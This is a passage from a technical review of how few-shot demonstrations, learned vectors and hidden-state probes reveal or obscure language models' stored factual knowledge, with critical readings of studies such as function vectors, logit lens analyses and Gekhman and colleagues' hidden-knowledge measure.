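BERT's answer then changed to "Muslim", and its answer for the developer of iChat changed from Intel to Apple. The correction improved accuracy by up to 10 points in some set-ups, but on LAMA it lowered the scores of all four kinds of prompt, by as much as 16.7 points, mostly for the prompts whose default answers had scored well.

The defaults themselves probably come from pretraining. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, counted how often a phrase and an answer occur together in the training text. A correlation between these counts and a model's answers could have other causes, so they drew a graph of the factors involved and adjusted for the ones that could mislead:

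P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here X is the count statistic, Y is the model's answer and Z is the other factors. If the graph is right, this gives the effect of changing X alone. They found that such counts, including those that leave out the subject, affected the answers of all 32 models they studied.

The same study found that models also tend to name whatever appears most often with the subject, regardless of the question. Blanking out the subject can't detect this effect. In the study's example, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often occur together. When the name that appears most often with the subject is also the right answer, the model is scored as knowing a fact it may not have stored.

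### Tuning that nobody mentions

A person who tries several templates and publishes the best is doing by hand what LPAQA does automatically. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this tuned few-shot learning, because choosing the prompt uses many more labelled examples than the prompt contains. They point out that the GPT-3 team compared phrasings and numbers of examples on validation data. In true few-shot learning, the examples in the prompt are the only ones available for choosing it.

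Perez and colleagues measured the difference on LAMA questions in which names don't hint at the answer, using nine models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters. For each relation they had about 12 templates from LAMA and LPAQA, and five solved examples. The fair way to choose a template is cross-validation. The tester puts four of the examples in the prompt, records the probability the model gives to the right answer for the fifth, and repeats this with each example left out in turn. The tester then picks the template with the highest average log probability. Perez and colleagues averaged over all 120 orders of the examples so that the result would not depend on one lucky order.

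Templates chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the ones with the best held-out accuracy, closing only 20–40% of the gap between an average template and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best template 21% of the time, against 9% for a random pick. On most of the smaller models, it had only about a 56% chance of beating the average template. Smaller models with tuned prompts often outscored larger ones whose prompts were chosen without the held-out data, so comparing models can be misleading if only one had its prompt tuned.

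A template chosen on held-out answers may state the question more clearly, so the missing 5 to 7 points are not necessarily overcounting. But the chosen template can also score well by luck. Suppose 12 templates all have a true accuracy of 40%, and a tester scores each on 120 facts. Each score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the 12 will score around 47% on average.

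Choosing a template on one set of facts and scoring it on another removes this kind of luck. The template can still fit the common answers, because they are usually the same in both sets. All three learned methods kept their known facts separate from the test, and their prompts still came to favour the common answers.

### Do demonstrations supply answers as well?

Wu, Khan and colleagues recommend prompts made only of subject-object pairs, partly because of these problems. They argue that such a prompt removes the risks of overfitting and of hints in the wording "by construction". They are right about overfitting if the tester draws the pairs at random and keeps them, since nothing is then tuned. But the answers in the pairs can also give hints. In LAMA, about 60% of the answers for "native language" are French, so fifty random pairs would include around 30 with that answer. Someone who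 read them and then said "French" every time would get about 60% of the test right.

Multiple choice doesn't solve this, because someone who always picks French still gets every question right whose answer is French.

It is less clear whether models exploit this as much as trained prompts do. Models sometimes copy answers from the examples, as a small GPT-3 model did on LAMA. But Zhao and colleagues' "N/A" correction, which removes a prompt's bias much as Xu and colleagues' does, lowered the largest GPT-3's score on LAMA by only 0.2 points with eight examples in the prompt. If most of the model's right answers had been defaults, the correction should have lowered the score far more, as happened with OptiPrompt. The small drop is encouraging, although newly right answers may have offset newly wrong ones.

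Examples can also skew the distribution of a model's answers away from the true one. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) had models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the distribution of their answers with the true distribution. On one dataset, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 matched the true distribution better with no example than with one, whatever the example's label.

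The random-weight test does not carry over to demonstrations. An untrained network has never learned to use examples in its input, so it would score close to zero however much the examples gave away. Other controls would be more informative:

- Fit a word-count classifier to the demonstrations and score it on the test questions. This needs no language model and takes seconds.
- Keep the demonstrations, replace each test subject with an invented name of the same kind, and count how often the model still gives the original answer.
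- Ask about facts that date from after the model's training data, where it can only guess.
- Balance the answers in both the demonstrations and the test.

Researchers have run parts of this. Cao and colleagues' ten-example experiment excluded examples that contained the answer, but it covered only fill-in-the-blank models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) changed only the choice of examples, keeping the test questions, the template and the number of examples the same. The questions asked for a country's designated sport or a person associated with a company. Examples that made the relation clear gave higher accuracy than ambiguous ones, and the gap generally grew with more examples. This supports the view that demonstrations help by clarifying the question. It doesn't rule out that they also help by revealing common answers, unless both sets of examples revealed those answers equally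 well.

In a test of honesty, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) put truthful answers to other questions before the test question, which made a Qwen3 model's answers more honest. A control that put random chat in the same place also improved honesty notably, so most of the gain did not come from the examples' content. A factual test could check for the same effect by replacing its demonstrations with unrelated text of the same length.

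No published study seems to have run the full set on factual recall with demonstrations, but a tester can at least score the questions with uncommon answers separately. Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions about people's native languages, including all 60 where the answer is French. It got only 10 of the other 40 right, and that 25% is a much better guide to what it knows about individual people than the overall 70%.

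## What do the examples change inside the model?

When the labels in its examples were reversed, text-davinci-002 mostly gave wrong answers to questions it could otherwise get right. Its answers can't show whether it still computed the right label before giving the wrong one. To find out, researchers read the hidden states at each layer, or change them and see whether the answer changes.

### One vector in place of the examples

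Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model condenses its demonstrations into a single vector. One of their prompts is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which should continue with "Yellow". In their account, the early layers turn the demonstrations S into a vector θ that doesn't depend on the question x, and the later layers answer using only x and θ:

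T(S, x) = f(x; θ(S))

T is the model's ordinary answer to the full prompt, and f is the same model given only the question and the vector.

The test runs the model twice. In the first run, the prompt contains the demonstrations and a dummy question, "Plum →", and the researchers save the hidden state at the last arrow after a chosen layer. In the second, the prompt is only "Corn →". At the same layer, they replace the arrow's hidden state with the saved one, then run the remaining layers. The best layer, which they picked on separate data, was in the middle of the network.

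Over 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, the vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that demonstrations gave. The bare question reached only 10–20%. Four of the tasks involve facts, and these are LLaMA-13B's scores on them:

| Task | Bare question | With the vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Person to native language | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
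| Place to continent | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Place or person to religion | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The result for capitals is the most informative because nearly every country has a different capital, and the researchers computed the vector without the test country in the question. The link between country and capital therefore almost certainly came from LLaMA's weights. For continents, the vector could also have carried a common answer, as learned prompts did. When the researchers passed the capitals vector through the model's output step, the top ten tokens included "capital" and "cities", as well as "Paris", "Madrid" and "London". The vector seems to both identify the question and favour some well-known answers.

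An inserted vector can also override the demonstrations. When the prompt showed verbs changing to the past tense but the researchers inserted a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. How the model computes such a vector is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the demonstrations.

### The attention heads that carry the task

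In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of the network that produce the vector. They studied attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, has 448 of them.

They first averaged each head's output over many prompts with correct demonstrations. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured the change:

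effect = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

In GPT-J, the ten attention heads with the largest average effects mostly attend to the answers in the demonstrations. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task.

Adding this vector about a third of the way through the network raised accuracy on questions without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These are averages over six tasks, counting only questions the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations. The vector also works in ordinary prose. After "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J continued with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capitals vector added, it continued with Amsterdam.

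Todd and colleagues tested whether the vector simply makes the names of capitals more likely. They built a substitute that favoured the same 100 tokens as the original when passed through the output step. The substitute scored 58.1% on capitals, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 4.8% on antonyms, compared with 48.2%. Favouring the right kind of answer could therefore explain much, but not all, of the effect for capitals.

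In one case, a vector brought out knowledge that demonstrations had missed. The task was to name the capital of the last country in a list, so "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" should give Paris. With ten demonstrations, GPT-J got 32% right. Todd and colleagues then combined the vectors of three simpler tasks:

capital of last = copy last + capital of first − copy first

With this vector and no demonstrations, GPT-J got 60%. It must have stored many capitals that it failed to give after the demonstrations, perhaps because they didn't make the task clear enough. Combining vectors doesn't always work, though. For translating the last word into French, the combined vector scored 6%, while demonstrations scored 45%.

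### A map that the model builds but does not use

Demonstrations may also affect whether a model uses information already in its hidden states. Researchers have studied this with information the model learns from the prompt itself.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and prompted Llama-3.1-8B with a long random walk between neighbouring words. After enough steps, the words' hidden states formed a similar grid. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models could use such a map. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "two steps down", and asked for the partner of a new word. Open models got at most about 40% right on a 4×4 grid with this rule, but some passed 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates. The models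 could evidently follow the rule but couldn't reliably apply it to the map they had built, a kind of representation that Lepori and colleagues call inert.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed whole solved puzzles before the question as demonstrations. Each puzzle assigns fruit names to the points of a hidden grid and lists a walk of 48 to 80 steps. On a 4×4 grid, it then gives six pairs that show a move two steps to the right, and asks about another fruit. Each demonstration has the fruits in different places, so copying its answer doesn't help. The main tests used three Qwen3 base models, five grid shapes and between 0 and 32 demonstrations.

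Accuracy rose with demonstrations for every model and shape, then levelled off. The researchers also trained probes to read the map. A probe converts each fruit's hidden state h into a few coordinates, z = Wᵀh, and gives the probability that two fruits are neighbours as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(‖z₁ − z₂‖² − β))

Fruits with closer coordinates are more likely to be neighbours, and β sets the cut-off. The probes recovered the map about equally well however many demonstrations the prompt contained. A measure that needs no training, comparing distances between neighbours with distances between all pairs, also barely changed, so the extra accuracy didn't come from a better map.

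The map did move, however, to a different subspace, meaning a different set of directions. Probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, although the fruits kept nearly the same positions relative to one another. The average hidden state also shifted, almost at right angles to the directions that hold the map, but that angle is weaker evidence than the failed probes because unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

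### Erasing the map

A readable map may still play no part in the answer, so Matsutani and colleagues erased it. If h̄ is the average hidden state of all the fruits, and Π projects onto the directions that the probe uses, the erasure is

h ← h − Π(h − h̄)

Afterwards, every fruit has the same coordinates, so that probe can't distinguish them. The researchers did this at every layer, trained new probes on what was left, and repeated the process for 20 rounds.

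Any disturbance of this size might hurt the model's predictions. As a baseline, the researchers therefore picked the same number of random directions at right angles to the map and moved each hidden state equally far along them. The table shows how much each change lowered the log-probability of the right answer on the 4×4 square grid:

| Model | Map erased, no demonstrations | Random change, no demonstrations | Map erased, 16 demonstrations | Random change, 16 demonstrations |
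|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Without demonstrations, erasing the map in Qwen3-4B did 0.104 less damage than a random change, but with 16 demonstrations it did 0.054 more. The difference shifted in the same direction for all 15 combinations of model and shape, and the shift was statistically significant for 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations make the model rely more on the map.

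But much of the change comes from the baseline, the damage from random changes, which fell in all 15 cases. Damage from erasing the map rose in eight cases and fell in seven. Demonstrations seem to have made predictions more robust in general, but less so to losing the map. This is consistent with the model using the map more, but a clear rise in the damage from erasing it would be stronger evidence.

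The models also used a shortcut, ruling out fruits that couldn't be the answer. On a 4×4 grid, the six pairs and the question use 13 of the 16 fruits, which leaves only three candidates. When the researchers shuffled the walk in the question, which destroys the map, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, so most of their improvement may have come from ruling out fruits. Stronger closed models such as GPT-6.1-Terra, which passed 80% with 32 demonstrations, did clearly worse with a shuffled walk. Models with demonstrations also chose correctly among the three remaining candidates more than a third of the time, so ruling out fruits can't fully explain their accuracy.

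The study applies to factual tests only by analogy, because the fruit map comes from the prompt, while Peter Grünberg's birth year comes from pretraining. Park and colleagues found that the two kinds of information can be represented differently in the hidden states. When they put the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual order still dominated the two main directions of variation, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. So the fruit puzzle shows that a model can hold usable information without using it, but it doesn't show how often this happens with stored facts.

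### False labels, layer by layer

Text classification is closer to factual recall, because the model already knows from pretraining what words like "positive" mean. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models demonstrations from 14 classification datasets with every label consistently wrong. They then read the models' predictions at each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier hidden state:

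p_ℓ = softmax(W · LayerNorm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, W is the model's output matrix and LayerNorm is its usual rescaling step. The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false labels. Then the two separated, between layers 13 and 14 of GPT-J's 28 on nearly every dataset. With true labels accuracy kept improving, and with false ones it fell. Switching off the layers after a fixed point, layer 16 in GPT-J, recovered some of the loss:

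| Model | True labels | False labels | False labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% |

Stopping before the late layers recovered about 10 of the 28 points GPT-J had lost, but only one point for GPT-NeoX. The late layers clearly cause some of the loss in GPT-J, but stopping early is a poor way to recover a model's knowledge in general.

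Halawi and colleagues traced part of the damage from false labels to attention heads that copy labels from earlier examples of the same category. In a toy dataset that labels vegetables as "sport", such a head attends to the earlier "sport" labels when the model reads "beet". Switching off five of these heads in GPT-J narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with true and false labels by 38.9% on average, while switching off five random heads barely helped. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes the process as two steps, with the model learning the second from the results of the first, so a model may work out the true label and then swap it for the false one.

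This explanation probably doesn't extend to false birth years. Wrong labels can follow a rule, such as always swapping "positive" and "negative", but the wrong years in Wu and colleagues' lists didn't follow one. The copying heads would have nothing useful to copy, so something else must have lowered the probability of the right years.

### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

A wrong birth year for Einstein doesn't contradict anything a model has stored about Grünberg. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested direct contradictions in *Memory vs. Context?*, giving 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models gave the stored answer more often (a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of stored answers, over six kinds of fact). Replacing the one false sentence with a coherent false passage pushed every model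 towards the false answer.

The share of stored answers in Qwen3-14B differed by up to 95 percentage points between wordings of the question, for example between the question above and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found much less resistance to the prompt. With a single source in the prompt, four of its five models followed that source at least 94% of the time, however certain their stored knowledge was.

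Fouilhé and colleagues also put other text between the false sentence and the question. True sentences about other countries' capitals made nearly all the Pythia models less likely to repeat the false answer. An unrelated paragraph about plant cells made the larger models more likely to repeat it. With 128 tokens of that paragraph, Pythia-2.8B repeated the false answer 93% of the time, up from 29%. The true sentences are much like demonstrations, so their effect suggests that correct demonstrations can make a model more likely to return to its stored answer. In the logit lens results, the stored and false answers again separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

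Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, looked for what tips the choice. Qwen2.5-7B followed the prompt 90% of the time after "The grass is definitely purple", but only 14% after "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". From prompts where the claim was true, the researchers found a direction s at each layer that separates confident wording from doubtful wording. They then exchanged the amount z of that direction between matched prompts:

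h_doubtful ← h_doubtful + (z_confident − z_doubtful) s

Swapping it both ways at eight layers reproduced 68% of the difference in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Swapping random directions had almost no effect.

But a direction that identifies confident wording doesn't always affect the answer. Shih and colleagues applied directions learned from facts about countries to facts about states, and vice versa. The directions distinguished the two wordings almost perfectly, but changing any single layer along them moved the choice by less than 4 points, out of a natural difference of 45 to 49 points between the wordings.

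### Building or routing?

The examples create a new representation of the task in the model's hidden states. For stored facts, the evidence favours the view that this representation helps the model output knowledge it already has. The best support is the capitals experiment, in which a vector made without the test country still led LLaMA to the right capital.

Evidence from newer models supports the same conclusion. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The vectors worked best on tasks that a model could already do fairly well without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Nadaf takes this to mean that the vectors redirect existing abilities. The correlation is weaker evidence than the capitals result, since an easy task would probably score well with or without the vectors.

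Routing may work even when the hidden states don't contain a finished answer. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf's vectors worked although the logit lens had almost never found the right answer at any layer of the bare question. A more flexible classifier could read the answer in five of them, but nothing Nadaf tried could read it in the other five. The vector itself may have started the retrieval. If demonstrations do the same, a fact can be stored in the weights even if it is missing from the hidden states of a bare question.

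## How much does a model hold that its answers do not show?

GPT-J had stored many capitals that it failed to give after ten demonstrations. To find out how common such gaps are, researchers need a measure of knowledge that doesn't depend on the single answer a model writes. Gekhman and colleagues proposed such a measure in *Inside-Out* and applied it to three open models.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

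The measure starts from a list of plausible answers to one question, some right and some wrong, and a scoring function S that rates each of them. Pair every right answer a with every wrong answer b. The model's knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

K(q; S) = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, b)]

Here q is the question, Ω is the set of pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a tie counts as a failure. For each fact, K is averaged over all wordings of the question, and an average of 1 means the model has perfect knowledge of the fact according to S.

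A scoring function is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function T beats every external function by a clear margin Δ:

average K(T) > max over external S of average K(S) + Δ

One of the study's questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, and the reference answer is Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are Gemma-2-9B's scores for four of the candidates:

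| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Same, averaged per token | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| K | 1/4 | 0/4 | 1/4 | 4/4 |

For P(True), the tester shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct. The first three scores are external, and the probe is internal. The two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and the two wrong ones, "BMW" and "BMW Group", make four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of writing each answer ranks only one pair correctly, placing "Volvo" above "BMW Group". P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" but ties it with "BMW Group". The probe ranks all four pairs correctly.

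K depends on which wrong answers are on the list. The study's list for this question also included "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". With those two added, K is 0.375, 0.25 and 0.625 for the external scores and still 1 for the probe. P(True) improves so much because the added answers are easy to reject. Gekhman and colleagues therefore took the wrong answers from the model's own output, which includes ones that are harder to reject, such as "BMW".

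K also does not account for how confident the score is. The probe gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being right, but the answer passes because the wrong ones score even lower. The example illustrates the measure well, but it is weak evidence of recall, because a rule that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would also get every pair right without any information about buses.

### Three models and four relations

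The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each had to answer about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the manufacturers of products, the record labels of musicians and the authors of books. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are usually unambiguous and hard to guess. A country's capital is easier to guess because there are only about 200 capitals.

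For each question, the study took the answer the model gave when it chose the most likely token at each step, then sampled 1,000 more. The reference answer was missing from these for 64% of questions, so the study added it. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged which candidates were right. In a check against human labels, the judge found nearly all the right answers, while exact string matching would have found only 19–40%, depending on the relation. For questions about manufacturers, about one in eleven of the answers the judge accepted was wrong.

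The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. Each question was paired with that correct answer and a wrong one sampled from the same model. The researchers chose this setup because they feared that a probe trained on ordinary right and wrong answers would learn to tell questions the model knows from questions it doesn't, which would not help rank several answers to the same question.

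The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For example, if the best external score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a 40% relative gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly.

P(True) was the best external score in all 12 combinations, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. Llama's probe beat the two scores based on the probability of writing the answer by a much wider margin. So a good part of the knowledge missing from Llama's answers can easily be elicited by asking it to check a proposed answer, without looking at its hidden states.

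### Answers that never came up

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. A stricter count includes only questions where no right answer came up in any form, the reference answer had a probability below 1%, and the probe ranked every pair correctly. These were 7.2% of all questions, or about one in eight of those where every sample was wrong.

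Chance is unlikely to explain this. If a question had 50 different wrong candidates, a random ordering would put the right answer first only about 2% of the time. The probe also can't simply have learned to prefer likely answers. In its training data, the right answer was always the model's first choice, so a probe that ranked answers by likelihood would have put these never-sampled answers near the bottom.

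A probe trained to predict correctness from a model's hidden states might have learned something else. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, regardless of whether the result is true. However, *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that on factual questions, a model's own hidden states predict whether its answers are correct better than another model's do.

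The probe was of limited use for getting better answers out of the models. These are the average accuracies over the three of them:

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most probable of the sampled answers | 22.3% |
| Probe's favourite among the sampled answers | 23.7% |
| Probe's favourite, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Any sampled answer is right | 44.3% |

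Using the probe to choose among the candidate answers added 2.5 points to the normal score. It would have added almost 11 points if the candidates had always included the right answer, but only someone who already knows the answer can add it to the list.

The last row also shows a risk in counting a fact as known if the model gets it right at least once. By that standard the models know 44.3% of the answers, about twice the share they normally give. But the probe often failed to pick out the right answer when it was among the model's attempts, and Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of these correct answers were guesses.

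### Three scores standing in for all of them

The definition requires comparing the probe with every possible external function, but the study tried only three. The 40% is therefore the difference between one probe and three external scores. The difference between the best possible scores of each kind could be larger or smaller, since a better internal score would widen the gap and a better external one would shrink it.

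Taken literally, the definition is also very hard to satisfy. The output probabilities are softmax(Wh + b), where h is the last hidden state. The vocabulary has far more tokens than h has dimensions, so anyone who knows W and b can normally work out h from the full list of probabilities. A probe on the last layer could then be rewritten as a function of those probabilities, which would make it external. A probe on an earlier layer avoids this only if the later layers lose the information it uses. It seems fairer to describe the result as knowledge that the usual ways of scoring answers miss.

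The comparison was also uneven because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores required no training on labelled data. The probe did almost as well with 1,000 questions, but that is still far more labelled examples than a few-shot prompt normally contains.

### One zero-shot prompt

None of the prompts printed in the study's appendix contains a demonstration. Llama and Mistral were told to reply with only the correct entity, or with "None" if they couldn't answer. That wording didn't work well enough on Gemma, so it got a shorter instruction without the "None" option. Gemma's larger gap may therefore be partly due to its prompt. To save computation, the study also used only one wording of each question, although the definition averages over all wordings.

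Gekhman and colleagues adjusted the instructions until the models consistently answered with the right kind of thing, such as a person when asked for a spouse. After that, they saw little difference in performance between versions of the instructions. They didn't optimise the prompts further and acknowledge that a carefully written instruction might do significantly better.

Using a single prompt matters most for the answers that never came up. Sampling 1,000 times varies the tokens picked, but the prompt stays the same. If "Volvo B58" makes Gemma continue as though the question were about an engine, it may do so in nearly all 1,000 attempts. PaLM 2 produced its MaybeKnown facts with some sets of examples but not others, so some of the 7.2% might well appear under another prompt.

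### Could demonstrations close the gap?

Demonstrations would help less here than they did on LAMA, because the instructions already got the models to give answers of the right type. K depends on how a model ranks answers of the same type, and ten examples hardly improved that ranking in Cao and colleagues' experiment on BERT. If newer models behave like BERT in this respect, putting examples before the question would hardly raise K when each answer is scored by the model's probability of writing it.

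P(True) could benefit in a different way. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied how examples affect this kind of judgement, using logic instead of facts. They gave models premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

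The researchers then measured the model's preference for "YES" over "NO" as the difference in log probability, m, the same kind of score as in the true-or-false tests. A valid conclusion had a higher m than an invalid one 88.7% of the time, and a probe on the hidden states reached 96.4%. So most of the information the probe found was already in the output probabilities. But m was above zero for every conclusion, so the model always answered "YES". Moving the cut-off for "YES" from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy to 81.0%.

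Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 81.4%. They moved the average m from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero. The ordering of the conclusions changed much less. On the trials used for this comparison, the chance that a valid conclusion outscored an invalid one rose from 88.0% to 89.3%.

Suppose a model scores a right answer at m = 5 and a wrong one at m = 4, and demonstrations lower both scores by 4.5. The model first outputs "YES" for both answers, then "YES" for the right one and "NO" for the wrong one, so its accuracy on the pair rises from 50% to 100%. But K stays at 1 because the right answer scores higher both times. Demonstrations that mostly shift the scores together can therefore greatly improve a model's true-or-false answers without closing a gap measured by K.

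Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. The evidence is strong on their own task, where the probe's lead fell from 7.6 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.8 at 8 billion. But the conclusion doesn't carry over easily to the factual study by Gekhman and colleagues. They calculated P(True) from the model's preference between two answer letters, which ranks candidates in the same order as m does, so their external scores already included this kind of measurement, and the probe still did better.

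Demonstrations might help with those letters. In the factual study, A stood for correct and B for incorrect. Villuri and colleagues also tried letters, with B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. P(True) was the best external score in the factual study, so its ranking can't have been backwards there, but the models may have applied the letter code unreliably. A few solved examples would make the code clearer, which could change the ranking as well as the cut-off.

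A better few-shot prompt would probably narrow the gap, but there is no good reason to think it would close it. Adding some of the probe's labelled answers to the P(True) prompt as demonstrations and recalculating K on the same questions would test this directly.

### Right answers among the likeliest tokens

Tao and colleagues looked for unspoken knowledge without using a probe. In their example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. Their measure, Hits@k, counts how often part of the right answer is among the k likeliest tokens:

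Hits@k = (questions with a match in the top k) / (all questions)

They used the two-example prompt that allows "unsure", which can hold back correct answers. The table shows percentages for the most popular subjects in DBpedia:

| Model | Normal accuracy | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 11.2 | 57.8 | 67.9 | 86.7 | 92.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.8 | 48.3 | 61.3 | 83.4 | 90.5 |
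| Llama2-70B | 16.0 | 25.9 | 34.9 | 59.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.2 | 23.3 | 32.9 | 59.8 | 75.3 |

(The paper's main text gives 57.9% for Llama3-8B on DBpedia at k = 5. Its appendix gives the 48.3% above and lower figures for less popular subjects, so the two don't agree.)

Tao and colleagues take these figures to mean that models store far more facts than their answers show. But the test for a match is very loose. A token counts if it shares three consecutive letters with the right answer, so "Boston" would match "Washington" because both contain "ton". With 100 tokens to choose from, accidental matches must be common, but the study has no baseline to show how common.

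Several of the results look like accidental matches. Qwen2-1.5B answers about one question in 80 correctly, yet it beats Llama2-70B at k = 50 and k = 100. On questions about books, Llama3-8B scores 67.8% at k = 100, while the much larger Llama3-70B scores only 44.2%. Llama3-8B's normal accuracy falls from 9.8% on the most popular DBpedia subjects to 5.1% on the least popular, but its Hits@100 falls only from 90.5% to 87.1%. Tao and colleagues infer that popularity affects storage less than it affects answers. Accidental matches would produce the same pattern, because they don't depend on how well the model knows the subject.

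Even exact matches would need a baseline, because 100 tokens could cover half the countries in the world when the answer is a country. Scoring each question against the right answer to a different question about the same relation would provide one. If Hits@100 stayed near 80%, most of the 90.5% would not depend on the question's subject. Until someone runs this check, the figures for small k are weak evidence of knowledge that the model's answers do not show, and the figures for k = 100 are almost no evidence of it.

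### One right answer in fifty

If a model has stored a fact that it doesn't normally give, further training should get it to give that fact more easily than one it has never stored. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested this on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs of disease in which every term has a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (poor coordination). They sampled 50 answers per term from Llama-3.1-8B and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one answer was right.

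Treating one right answer in 50 tries as knowledge would be far too generous for a question about someone's profession, but a code is much harder to guess. The experiment also covered the Gene Ontology, which has 39,354 terms. Random guessing among that many codes would produce at least one right answer in 50 tries for about 0.5 of the 379 terms tested. The model produced one for 40. Its guesses would favour common codes, so 0.5 is too low an estimate of chance, but guessing seems unlikely to explain most of the 40.

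They then trained the model on 800 terms from the first catalogue, going through the whole set 20 times. Before training, the model gave the right code for 2.8% of the terms when always taking the likeliest token. By the end it had learned 71.9%:

| | Latent knowledge | No latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the 20th pass | 98.4% | 69.7% |
| Average number of passes needed | 2.9 | 11.4 |

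Terms for which at least 10% of sampled answers were right needed 1.0 pass on average, compared with 3.4 for the other terms with latent knowledge.

Latent knowledge might just be a sign that a term is common in medical writing. To allow for this, the researchers used a Cox model, a standard method in medical statistics for studying how long something takes to happen:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

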